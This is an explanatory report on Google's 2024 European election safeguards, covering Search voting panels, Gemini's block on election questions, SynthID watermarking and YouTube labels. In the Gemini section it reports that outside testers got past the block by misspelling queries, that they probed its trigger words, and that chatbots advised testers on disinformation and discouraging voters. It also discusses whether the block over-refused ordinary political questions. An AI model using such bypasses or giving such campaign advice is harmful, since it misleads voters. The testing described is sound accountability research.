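# Google's AI election safeguards for the 2024 European Parliament elections

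## What Google promised before the June 2024 vote

Google announced its safeguards for the 2024 European Parliament elections in February 2024, four months before voters in the European Union's 27 member states went to the polls on 6–9 June. The measures covered Google's search engine, its video platform YouTube, its advertising business and its chatbot Gemini, and many of them dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). Each promise raises three separate questions: whether Google carried it out, whether the measure worked as designed, and whether it changed what voters saw or believed. The third is by far the hardest to answer.

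Two worries about AI prompted the announcement. One was deepfakes, which realistically imitate a person's voice or image. According to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), someone had already used apparently AI-made audio of President Biden to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary, and in a similar recording in Slovakia, a leading candidate seemed to talk about rigging the September 2023 election. The other worry was that chatbots could mislead voters without anyone intending it. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, so a voter who asks one for a registration deadline may get the wrong date.

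Google ran the search engine that people use to look up how to vote, a platform where campaigns and their opponents post video, a large market for political ads, and a chatbot that could produce false statements. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *Fighting misinformation online*, put the electorate at up to 400 million citizens.

### The February post

Annette Kroeber-Riel (2024), Google's vice-president for government affairs and public policy in Europe, published the company's list on its Keyword blog on 9 February 2024. Google's *Supporting the Elections for European Parliament in 2024* (2024), the February post for short, mixes announcements with descriptions of rules that Google already applied. These items were new or unfinished on the day, with Google's own timing words in quotation marks:

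- Voting details in Search, such as ID requirements and registration deadlines: "in the coming months".
- Limits on the types of election question that Gemini would answer: "soon".
- A duty on YouTube creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, with a label for viewers: "over the coming months".
- Prebunking videos, which teach people to recognise manipulation techniques before they meet them, as ads in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland: "this spring".
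- Gemini's double-check feature, which looks for web content that supports an answer: "now rolling out" in EU countries.
- A website with resources and training for campaigns: "we're launching". Google aimed "in 2024" to build on the 2,500 people it had trained for the 2019 elections.
- Membership of C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a media file: "recently joined".

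The rest of the post described measures already in force:

- Verification of election advertisers, a notice of who paid for each ad, a public archive of the ads and limits on targeting.
- A duty on election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content.
- YouTube's bans on seriously harmful manipulated media and on some false claims about democratic processes.
- Prominence for authoritative news sources on YouTube, and information panels beside election searches and videos.
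- SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark (a hidden signal that a matching detector can find) for AI-made images and audio.
- "About this image", a Search tool for looking into where a picture came from.
- Free security tools for campaigns, and teams that track influence operations and hacking.
- Money for media literacy and fact-checking, chiefly €25 million for the European Media and Information Fund.

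Google's promises were vague about timing. It gave a season only for the prebunking campaign and a numerical target only for the training. A promise to do something "soon" is hard to break, so the useful test is whether each measure was working early enough before 6 June to make a difference.

Six weeks later, at a Google event in Brussels on 21 March, Kroeber-Riel made more pledges. The largest was €1.5 million for the European Fact-Checking Standards Network to set up a coalition of more than 40 news and fact-checking organisations and a shared database of false election claims. Google also promised a $1 million grant to ThinkYoung, a Belgian think tank, for work with young voters, and a public page of charts showing which parties, candidates and topics people were searching for.

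### Binding law and voluntary pledges

Google made these promises while some of its services were subject to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The law puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission's *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) lists five Google services among those it designated in April 2023: Search, YouTube, Play, Maps and Shopping. Gemini is not on that list. Google must assess the risks that each designated service poses to elections and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

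That duty was binding, but it left the choice of measures to the company. No article of the DSA required Google to show a voting panel or restrict a chatbot. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out that the system relies on platforms' self-assessments and needs transparency to work. There was little transparency during the campaign. The first risk assessments became public only in November 2024, five months after the vote, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*.

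The European Commission filled in some of the detail with guidelines. According to its *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024), it opened consultation on a draft on 8 February, the day before Google's post, published the guidelines on 26 March and formally adopted them on 26 April, less than six weeks before polling began. In the text itself, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), the Commission advised companies to have their measures running at least one to six months before an electoral period. A company that waited for the formal text could have met only the short end of that range.

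Much of the European Commission's advice resembles Google's list. It recommended panels with official voting information, prebunking, watermarks or similar marks on AI-made content, and warnings that chatbots make mistakes. But the Commission also asked for evidence of the safeguards' effects, which the February post lacks. It wanted companies to set performance measures for each safeguard, for example by A/B testing (showing a feature to one group of users, withholding it from another and comparing the two), and to publish a review after the election.

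The guidelines were recommendations with some legal weight. A platform that departed from them had to prove to the Commission that its own measures were equally effective, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

In mid-March the Commission also sent requests for information about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to eight services, including Google Search and YouTube. Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024) gives the deadlines as 5 April for the questions about elections and 26 April for the others. The Commission could escalate if an answer was unsatisfactory, as it did in May when it sent Microsoft a legally binding request about its search engine Bing. Microsoft faced fines of up to 1% of yearly income or worldwide turnover if it missed the new deadline, according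 to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The Commission later counted more than fifty requests to large platforms and search engines, on elections and disinformation among other matters. It opened formal proceedings against Meta and X over platform manipulation and deceptive ads, according to its memo *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024). The memo mentions no such case against Google.

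Two further sets of commitments were voluntary. The older is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which online companies first adopted in 2018 and revised in 2022. By the time of the vote, it had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Ó Fathaigh, 2024). Signatories choose which measures to follow, and Google marked 19 as "not subscribed" in its report for the first half of 2024. The Code did not become a Code of Conduct under the DSA, with independent yearly audits, until 1 July 2025. The European Commission now also uses it as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has met its duty to reduce risks, which it did not do at the time of the vote.

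On 16 February, a week after the February post, Google and other technology companies announced a joint accord on deceptive AI in elections at the Munich Security Conference. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) counts twenty signatories. They agreed to work on marking AI-made media, to try to detect deceptive material on their platforms and to respond to what they found. The wording is cautious ("seeking to", "working toward", "as appropriate"), and the scope is narrower than the publicity suggested. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive election content as AI-made audio, video and images, so it does not cover a chatbot that types out the wrong polling date. The signatories also expressly excluded models meant mainly for business customers.

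### Google's report on itself

Most of the figures for what Google did during the campaign come from the company. Its report under the Code, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, covers January–June 2024 and includes an annex on the European elections. Signatories published their reports on 24 September 2024. Google's report is quite specific in places and is the only source for several measures.

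Google's numbers should be read with care because Google decided what to count and did the counting, more than nine months before the audits under the Code began. The body that wrote the common template asked signatories to give baselines with their data, such as the number of items labelled out of the total volume, but the election annex seldom includes them. Google also cautioned that its data depend on product changes and user settings and could vary substantially over time. The annex reuses long passages of the February post with the tense changed, so that "soon we will restrict" becomes "is restricting". In these passages, Google says that the measures existed but doesn't indicate how well they worked.

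Outside reviewers had similar complaints about the platforms in general. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) evaluates the same six months for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers. EDMO (2025) summarized the findings as consistent gaps in transparency, independent oversight and measurable outcomes across all the commitments examined. *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says* (Desmarais, 2025) lists the four companies assessed as Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

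There is no particular reason to doubt Google's counts, since a company can count quite accurately how often a box appears on its own website. But the two measures for which Google's figures are the main evidence show why the counts are hard to interpret.

### Voting information in Search and on YouTube

Google kept its promise about Search. It built two features, "How to Vote" and "How to Register", with the European Parliament, which collected the information from electoral authorities in all 27 EU countries. From the beginning of April until the end of the election, people who searched for how to vote or register found the rules on ID, registration, deadlines, postal voting and voting from abroad, in 22 languages. Google counted more than 115 million views of the two features. A third feature showed the results and accounted for 10% of Google's search traffic in the EU at its peak on 9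 June.

A month before the vote, YouTube (2024) described a more varied set of features: panels directing people who searched for voting information to Google's two features, panels showing a candidate's party, homepage reminders in the last weeks of the campaign, and links to results on election day. After the vote, YouTube (2024) said its election features had appeared to viewers in the EU more than 1.1 billion times.

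Google counted that total on 3 July, more than three weeks after polling closed. Over 300 million of the displays gave information on how to vote or register. Most of the remaining 800 million or so must have shown something else, such as candidate panels and election results, and results panels cannot help anyone vote. Google also reports 985 million displays for results panels and public service announcements together. This figure overlaps with the 300 million, since the two add up to more than the total.

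The view count also does not measure how many voters were informed. One person who searched four times may account for four views, so 115 million views could represent far fewer people. Some will have scrolled past, and others will have already known the answer. Google did not publish the number of people who opened the official pages or a comparison with similar users who saw no panel. An A/B test of the kind the Commission recommended could have provided that comparison.

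The smaller number, for Search, is probably the better evidence. People who search for "how to vote" want to know, so a correct official answer at the top of the page very likely helps them. A reminder on the YouTube homepage reaches people who came for something else, perhaps including some who would never have looked, but a display count doesn't show whether they read it.

### Security training for campaigns

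The only numerical benchmark in the February post was for security training. Google had trained more than 2,500 campaign and election officials, online and in person, before the 2019 elections, and it aimed to build on that. In the Code report, Google put the 2024 figure at 3,500 campaigners, which looks like a 40% increase.

The 2019 figure covers only security training, while the 2024 figure covers "trainings and briefings" on election integrity and on tackling misinformation, so it may include people who attended a talk but learned nothing about protecting an account. Google reached more people on a broader range of subjects, but the figures don't show whether it trained more people in security.

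Google offered campaigns its Advanced Protection Program, which adds stricter defences to high-risk accounts, and physical security keys that block phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password. The outcomes of these protections should be easier to measure than those of voter information. Google could have reported how many campaigns enrolled, or how many protected accounts attackers broke into, but the election annex includes neither figure.

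Google's Project Shield is a free service that protects websites against floods of junk traffic meant to knock them offline. During the four days of voting, it recorded more attacks on the sites it protects than in previous elections. Poland received the most attacks, followed by Ireland and Romania, and attacks peaked on 9 June. Google did not publish the number of attacks or how many of the sites stayed online.

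## Gemini's refusal to answer election questions

Google's main safeguard for Gemini was to withhold answers to election questions, whereas for Search and YouTube it was to add official information. In its February post, Google promised to restrict Gemini "soon", "out of an abundance of caution". Outsiders could check this promise more easily than most of the others because anyone could ask Gemini a question and see the response. Several groups did so between March and September 2024, so the evidence doesn't depend on Google's own counts.

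### How the election block works

When the restriction applied, Gemini gave a stock reply: "I'm still learning how to answer this question. In the meantime, try Google Search." In March 2024, TechCrunch got this message for queries about parties and candidates. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reported that Gemini gave a similar reply when asked who Donald Trump is, and referred users to Search even when they asked about registering to vote.

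Google published no description of the mechanism. The fullest outside account comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes a filter outside the language model, the part of a chatbot that composes the text. The filter checks the user's question and the model's answer and estimates how risky the conversation is. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the filter discards the answer and shows the stock reply, leaving the model unchanged. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, by Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), calls this "active" moderation and uses "passive" moderation to mean retraining the model to produce different answers.

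The most direct evidence for a separate filter comes from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, whose web page code puts the stock reply in a different element from ordinary answers. The evidence for Gemini is indirect but fairly strong. Its refusals followed a fixed form, translated into the user's language, and Google's models answered election prompts when researchers accessed them outside the app or website.

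A filter like this can block a harmless question (a false positive) or let a risky one through (a false negative), and a threshold that reduces one error tends to increase the other. Google evidently preferred to block too much. AI Forensics removed election-related words from its prompts, step by step, until the chatbots answered, and found that far more words triggered the block in Gemini than in Copilot. However, TechCrunch got answers from the early version of the filter by misspelling its queries.

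### From "soon" to a working block

Google announced the restriction for the American elections in December 2023 and repeated the announcement for Europe in February. On 12 March, Google's *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024) reported that the rollout had begun. TechCrunch understood that the restriction was already live in the United States and was starting to reach India and other major countries with elections in the coming months.

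In Europe it was still patchy. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit based in Berlin, put ten questions about the European elections to each of four chatbots in ten languages. It did so on 11–14 March, according to Euronews, just as the rollout was under way. Six of the questions dealt with voting and the electoral process, and four were political, such as which party to choose if one worries about immigration. Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) gives these results for Gemini's 100 responses:

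| Result | Responses |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | 39 |
| Partly correct | 15 |
| Incorrect | 12 |
| No answer | 34 |

Gemini answered only 66 of 100 questions, and 27 of those answers, about 41%, were wholly or partly wrong. Summaries usually give the figure as 27 of 100 responses, the same as for Copilot, but Copilot answered every question. Gemini gave a wrong election date in four languages, and in Lithuanian it invented an election observation mission by the European Parliament. DRI marked leniently, accepting vague answers as long as they were not inaccurate.

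Gemini's refusals followed no clear pattern. It consistently declined to answer in Spanish but answered most questions in the other nine languages, and it sometimes answered a question in one language and refused it in another. DRI noted that in early April Gemini was still giving out information on how to vote.

DRI published the study on 11 April. Google then told Euronews that it had extended the restrictions to every question in the study and all ten languages. According to Politico's *AI chatbots spread falsehoods about the EU election, report finds*, its reporters tried a dozen similar queries, and the chatbots either declined to answer or linked to EU websites.

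AI Forensics and Nieuwsuur, a current affairs programme on Dutch public television, investigated whether chatbots would help someone run a dishonest campaign. They gave Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT ten requests for campaign advice, in English and Dutch. The chatbots repeatedly recommended disinformation and gave detailed advice on discouraging people from voting. After Nieuwsuur told the companies what it had found, the researchers repeated the requests, and Gemini refused all ten in both languages.

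Democracy Reporting International (DRI) tested the chatbots again on 22 and 24 May, asking five questions about the electoral process in each of the same ten languages. Gemini answered none of the 50, according to DRI's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*. In the same test, Copilot gave 11 wholly or partly wrong answers, and two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT gave 14 and 12. Google had therefore kept its promise at least two weeks before polling began, and probably by the second half of April.

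DRI and AI Forensics both link the change to their own findings. Romano and colleagues write that Gemini and Copilot gained a new moderation layer as a result of their investigation, though they also credit the Commission's request for information. None of these tests could have prompted the original policy, because Google had announced it months earlier and DRI was already getting the stock reply in Spanish in March.

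The tests more plausibly made the block broader or brought it forward in Europe. The evidence is strongest for DRI's test, because Google described the extension in terms of DRI's questions and languages. The case for Nieuwsuur is weaker because AI Forensics did its follow-up work on Gemini in late April, probably after Google had made the extension it described to Euronews, so a single change could explain both results. The Commission's 5 April deadline for answers about elections also fell in those few weeks. Nobody outside Google can tell from this sequence what the company would have done without the tests.

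### Tests from May to July

On 8 May, the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV published a broader test, Marinov's *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections*, which put twelve questions to three chatbots in German, English and Russian. The questions covered the European elections, international politics, climate change and Covid-19. Gemini refused every political question except whether China is democratic. It answered with a clear no in German but hedged in English and Russian. It also answered the questions about climate change and vaccines.

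Marinov's result suggests that the block covered topics well beyond voting. Gemini refused, for example, to answer whether Ukraine's president is a dictator, a question that has little to do with electing members of the European Parliament. Google told CORRECTIV that restricting most election-related queries was a responsible approach, given the known limits of language models, but did not respond to questions about individual answers.

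On 4 and 5 June, just before the vote, researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism tried six questions on chatbots, including Gemini, in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Three concerned basic facts, such as the date of the election, and three concerned false claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) reports that Gemini usually sent the user to Search. When asked in Spanish about a rumour that EU officials could retire at 50, however, it correctly called the rumour false but gave the minimum age as 60, when the pension age is 66. The researchers stressed that this was not systematic research, and at most 24 questions per chatbot are too few for a reliable error rate. The results do suggest that the block was working in the EU's four most populous countries in the last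 days of the campaign.

AI Forensics ran the largest test of the consumer version of Gemini on 16–20 July, more than a month after the vote. The researchers tested 20 prompts, half about the European elections and half about the American ones, each in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Gemini blocked 98 of the 100 prompts. The two exceptions were requests in German for the latest election news, which Gemini answered with lists of mostly irrelevant links to YouTube Music.

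Romano and colleagues compare this 98% with a rate of around 50% for Copilot and describe both as coming from the same sample, but the samples were quite different. For the Copilot figure on the European elections, an automated system ran 50 prompts twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 1,000 queries. The researchers typed the Gemini prompts by hand, using a smaller selection that mixed prompts about the two elections and left out five of the languages.

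In English, Copilot blocked 90% of the prompts about the European elections and 96% of those about the American ones, while Gemini blocked all 20 of its prompts. In German, Copilot blocked only 28% of the European prompts and 20% of the American ones, while Gemini blocked 18 of 20. Google's block was clearly more consistent across languages, but calling it "twice as effective" would be wrong because the two chatbots performed similarly in English.

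### The gap in the API

Google blocked election questions in Gemini's consumer app and website but not in its API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own products. Few voters use an API directly, but they may use another company's chatbot without knowing that it runs on Gemini.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, tested the API before three German state elections in September 2024. In a first round, from 29 July to 12 August, the group and its partner CASM Technology repeatedly sent 512 prompts to models from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft and analysed 107,021 answers (Marsh, 2024, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*). They found the chatbots were still not reliable sources on elections.

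Google replied that people normally use Gemini through the app or website, that it could not reproduce the answers there, and that its own tests showed the block working as intended. AlgorithmWatch's final report, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, supports Google's claim about the website, calling the browser version "extremely effective" at blocking election queries.

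AlgorithmWatch's final report found that 45% of answers from Gemini's API were inaccurate before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September, and 60% before the one in Brandenburg three weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also tested through an API, was inaccurate about 14% of the time. AlgorithmWatch asked Google why the API didn't also refuse election questions, given its high error rate. Google explained why most users wouldn't encounter these errors, but didn't answer the question.

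The API figures also give a rough idea of how often the blocked answers would have been wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a model may run with different settings and hidden instructions in the app, and German state elections are a narrower subject than European ones. Still, the 45% from the API is close to the 41% error rate among the answers DRI received from the consumer version in March.

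### Refusing or answering

DRI called Google's approach responsible, arguing that voters are better off getting no information and looking elsewhere than getting a partly wrong answer. A wrong answer can prevent someone from casting a valid vote. A person who believes that registration is complicated may give up, even in a country where it is automatic. In the Reuters Institute's test, another chatbot, Perplexity, wrongly told an Italian user that people could vote for more than one party, which would have spoiled the ballot. Chatbots give wrong answers like this in the same confident tone as correct ones. A refusal was a minor inconvenience by comparison, since users could easily find official voting information through Google Search.

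The drawbacks of Gemini's refusals are clearest with simple factual questions. The Reuters Institute asked chatbots when the election would take place and how many members people were electing. A voter might reasonably expect them to know both, though ChatGPT got the number of members wrong in two languages. Refusing also leaves rumours uncorrected, whereas ChatGPT correctly rejected a false claim that the EU was about to restrict people's showers and cited official sources.

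DRI's main recommendation in April was a middle option between refusing and answering freely, in which chatbots would link to the electoral authorities without generating any information themselves. Gemini instead sent people to a search engine, where they had to type the question again and choose a result. This was safer than answering but less helpful than the links DRI had recommended, and Google already had the official material.

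AI Forensics supported blocking risky election questions and regretted that Google had not done so in the API. But it complained that none of the companies documented what they blocked or gave researchers a proper way to test it. As people come to rely on chatbots for information, the group argued, undocumented filters could give these companies arbitrary power over what users can find out. It rejected the argument that secrecy stops people from getting round the filters, because anyone determined enough to try could run their own model.

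There was some reason to worry that Gemini might treat politicians unevenly. Marinov cites a 2023 study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, which found that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, refused 90% of questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, compared with 30–40% for Joe Biden, Volodymyr Zelensky and Alexei Navalny. This difference doesn't show that Google intended to protect Putin, but users can't tell whether a refusal comes from a rule, an error or a political choice. A published list of restricted topics would help.

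The evidence favours DRI's position on questions about how to vote, at least for the Gemini of 2024, because a chatbot that gets two in five answers wrong should not be explaining postal voting. The case for also blocking general political questions, as Gemini did, is much weaker, because DRI had found in March that the chatbots mostly stayed neutral on them.

None of these tests measured what people did after Gemini refused to answer. Some presumably went to Search and found the official answer, while others may have tried a different chatbot or given up. The block very likely kept some false statements from reaching voters, but how many voters is unknown. The Reuters Institute noted that relatively few people were using chatbots for news and information at the time.

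### Gemini and elections since 2024

In a post before the American election in November 2024, Google said that it was extending the restrictions to AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in Search), AI summaries of YouTube live chats, Gems (customised versions of the Gemini chatbot) and image generation in Gemini. This partly addressed AlgorithmWatch's concern that the same errors might appear in Search. Google's list covered consumer products and did not mention the API.

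It is unclear how much of the block remained in place. TechCrunch asked in March 2024 whether Google would lift it after that year's elections. The later evidence is hard to interpret because it comes from studies of political bias that were not designed to test the block.

Before the Netherlands' general election on 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two established Dutch voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match users' views to party positions. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) names Gemini as one of the four. According to the AP's *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Some parties almost never came first, even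 when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly.

If Gemini was recommending parties, its behaviour was very different from July 2024. Google may have relaxed the block, or the AP may have used the API, where the block had never applied. The AP did not specify in its announcement which version it tested, or give a separate result for Gemini. It called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice, which is close to what Google had done voluntarily the year before.

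The AP tested chatbots again before the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, this time five, including Gemini. Beeble, a company blog and a rather weak source, reports that fewer than 1% of the recommendations mentioned a specific local party, although such parties often do well in these elections. In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark also included Gemini in a study of political bias in language models. They urged people to use such models critically and cautiously, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

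AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, surveyed 1,220 Dutch citizens before the 2025 election and found that one in ten thought they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues. In March 2026, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that national law did not yet give it enough control over general chatbots that people use as voting aids, so the interior ministry was also relying on talks with the companies and on public awareness.

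## Marking AI-made content: SynthID, YouTube labels and ad disclosures

Google's election block stopped Gemini from answering. For AI-made images, audio and video, the company relied mainly on marks that show people how the material was made. The February post named four, which worked quite differently at the time of the vote:

| Mark | Who applied it | What it covered | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
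| SynthID watermark | Google, automatically | Output of Google's own AI tools | Google and selected testers |
| C2PA record | The maker of the camera, software or AI tool | Files whose maker attached a record | Anyone with software that reads it |
| YouTube label | Usually the uploader, sometimes YouTube | Realistic altered or synthetic video | Viewers saw the label but could not verify it |
| Election ad disclosure | The advertiser | Realistic synthetic images, video and audio in election ads | Viewers saw the notice but could not verify it |

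None of these marks shows whether a claim is true. A party can illustrate an accurate statement with an AI image, and a real video of an old riot misleads viewers if someone presents it as yesterday's.

### How SynthID marks an image

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced SynthID for images in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder makes small changes to a picture's pixels after an image generator has finished it. The decoder gives a picture a score, and the system treats the picture as marked if the score passes a set threshold. The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt that produced it.

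The developers train the two networks to avoid both missed marks and false detections. They also require the visible difference between the original picture and the marked copy to stay below a small limit. During training they resize, compress and otherwise alter the pictures so that the decoder learns to recognise the mark after everyday editing.

The watermark can also carry a short hidden message, for example to identify which AI model made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but also easier to see, and a longer message makes it harder to keep the watermark both detectable and invisible.

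Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of alteration. It detected 99.98% of the marked pictures at random strengths of alteration and 99.72% at the most severe settings. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, so a platform that scanned a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 1,000.

These results are strong, but they come from DeepMind's own test of a 2025 version, not of the watermark Google used during the European campaign.

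### How SynthID marks text

Google extended its SynthID watermark to text in the Gemini app and website on 14 May 2024, just over three weeks before voting began. SynthID marks text by influencing the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and draws one at random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that replaces this single draw with a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates, and hidden scores decide which one wins. A formula computes the scores from a secret key and the four preceding tokens, so a token that scores well in one place may score badly in another.

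Suppose the model has written "The campaign was" and draws eight candidates, some of them more than once. The hidden scores, one for each round, might look like this:

| Candidate | Times drawn | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tough | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| close | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lively | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system pairs the eight candidates at random. In round 1, "tough" and "close" each beat a "long". The third "long" ties with "lively" and the other "close" ties with the other "tough", and random tie-breaks go to "long" and "close". That leaves "tough", "long" and two copies of "close". In round 2, one "close" beats "tough", and the other loses a random tie-break to "long". In round 3, the remaining "close" beats "long" by 1 to 0, so Gemini writes "The campaign was close".

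A reader notices nothing, since "close" was a natural choice. But someone with the key can recompute the score for every word and average them. If zeros and ones are equally likely, ordinary text averages about 0.5, while marked text averages higher because high-scoring words were chosen more often.

Longer marked texts are much easier to identify. Suppose a marked text averages 0.6 over three rounds. Unmarked text would reach that average by chance less than once in a million times with 200 tokens, which give 600 scores, but about once in 13 times with 20 tokens, which give only 60. DeepMind's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per word, but short texts are still harder to identify.

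Predictable answers are also hard to watermark, because the tournament can only choose between words that the model was likely to use anyway. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A wrong polling date would have the same problem because it is also short and factual. The text watermark is therefore better suited to identifying long AI-written articles than chatbot errors like those testers found in Gemini in March.

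Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no sign that the watermark made the writing worse. Google DeepMind planned to release the text watermarking system as open source in the summer of 2024 so that other developers could use it. It did so in October, four months after the vote, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

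### What the watermark covered in June 2024

In June 2024, SynthID marked only material made with Google's own tools. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice-president, listed this material in a letter to US Senator Mark Warner three days before voting began: images from Gemini, ImageFX and other consumer services, text from the Gemini app and website, and video from Veo, a new video generator. Finding SynthID in a picture is good evidence that a Google tool made it, but a picture in which a detector finds nothing may be a photograph or come from another company's generator.

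European voters were unlikely to be making images with Gemini. Google launched the feature in February 2024, in English and in "most countries", according to its *Bard's latest updates* (Bard was Gemini's earlier name). But a 22 February correction to the news report *Google gemini ai photos people pause* states that Google confirmed the feature was not available in the European Economic Area, which includes the whole EU. Google's *Release updates* for Gemini list no European launch between March and June, but include an expansion of image generation to "more countries and languages" on 9 October. TestingCatalog's *Gemini's Saved Info feature pulled after early release issues* (2024) reports that EU users said they had gained access in September.

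Even outside Europe, Gemini was not making pictures of people. Google had paused the feature in February because some of the results were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). It did not announce the feature's return until the end of August (Reuters, 2024, *Alphabet to roll out image generation of people on Gemini after pause*). The pause was unrelated to the European elections, but it probably did more than SynthID to keep Gemini's images of candidates out of the campaign.

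In June 2024, voters almost certainly had no way to check a suspicious picture for the watermark themselves, and would have had to rely on Google, a fact-checker or their own judgement. As late as October 2025, Gowal and colleagues described the image verification service as open to "trusted testers", although Google had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In November 2025, Google added a check to the Gemini app that lets anyone upload an image and ask whether it carries SynthID.

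Restricting access to a detector improves security by giving attackers less to study. But it also means the public gets little direct use from the watermark, and outsiders cannot test how consistently Google applies it.

C2PA, by contrast, uses a signed record that anyone with suitable software can read. The record can contain far more detail than a watermark, and its signature reveals tampering. But the record is attached to the picture rather than built into it, and Gowal and colleagues note that files often lose this information by accident. They recommend using both methods, and warn that neither will do much about misinformation unless all the major companies adopt such tools and show the results to the public.

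In February 2024, Google correctly said that it had joined the C2PA coalition, but it promised nothing more about C2PA. Joining did not mean that Google's products attached C2PA records to content. Senator Warner asked specifically about "content credentials", the usual name for these records. Isakowitz's answer covered SynthID, ad disclosures and YouTube labels, but did not mention attaching C2PA records to the output of Google's tools.

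All of these measures were voluntary at the time. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, more than two years after the European vote. A general duty addresses SynthID's main limitation, which is that it covers only one company's tools, but people who want to deceive voters may choose tools whose makers ignore the law.

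### YouTube's altered or synthetic label

YouTube's label can cover videos made with any company's AI tool, but it depends mainly on uploaders being honest. Google introduced the promised label in mid-March 2024, well before the vote. Creators must declare realistic-looking content that is meaningfully altered or synthetic. On most videos, viewers see the label only if they expand the description. For sensitive topics such as elections, health, news and finance, YouTube also puts a more prominent label on the video itself.

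YouTube labels videos made with its own AI features, such as Dream Screen. It may also add a label when a creator has left one out, especially if the content could confuse or mislead viewers (O'Donovan, 2024, *Supporting the UK General Election in 2024*).

Google reports that the label appeared on the video player more than 40 million times across the EU between 30 May and 16 June 2024. Google's mention of the player suggests that the figure counts the prominent version of the label, which also appears on videos about health and finance. Google did not publish how many of these appearances were on videos about the election, how many different videos carried the label, or how many labels YouTube added itself.

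The figure of forty million displays shows that the label was in use, so Google kept its promise. It doesn't measure how many videos should have had a label and didn't. YouTube could have labelled nearly every view of a synthetic video, or only one in ten, and still reached that number. A higher number wouldn't necessarily be better, since it could reflect more honest creators or more synthetic content. Measuring coverage would require sampling videos, independently determining which ones needed a label, and counting how many of those had one.

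In *European politician crushes Spanish politician in the European Parliament* (2025), which EDMO republished, the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es examined a network of YouTube channels that invented confrontations between European and Spanish politicians. A typical video had a thumbnail, usually AI-made, of the two politicians facing each other, and a synthetic voice reading the story over stock photos. Maldita.es found 49 such channels active on 12 March 2025, nine months after the vote, with more than 400,000 subscribers and 32.2 million views.

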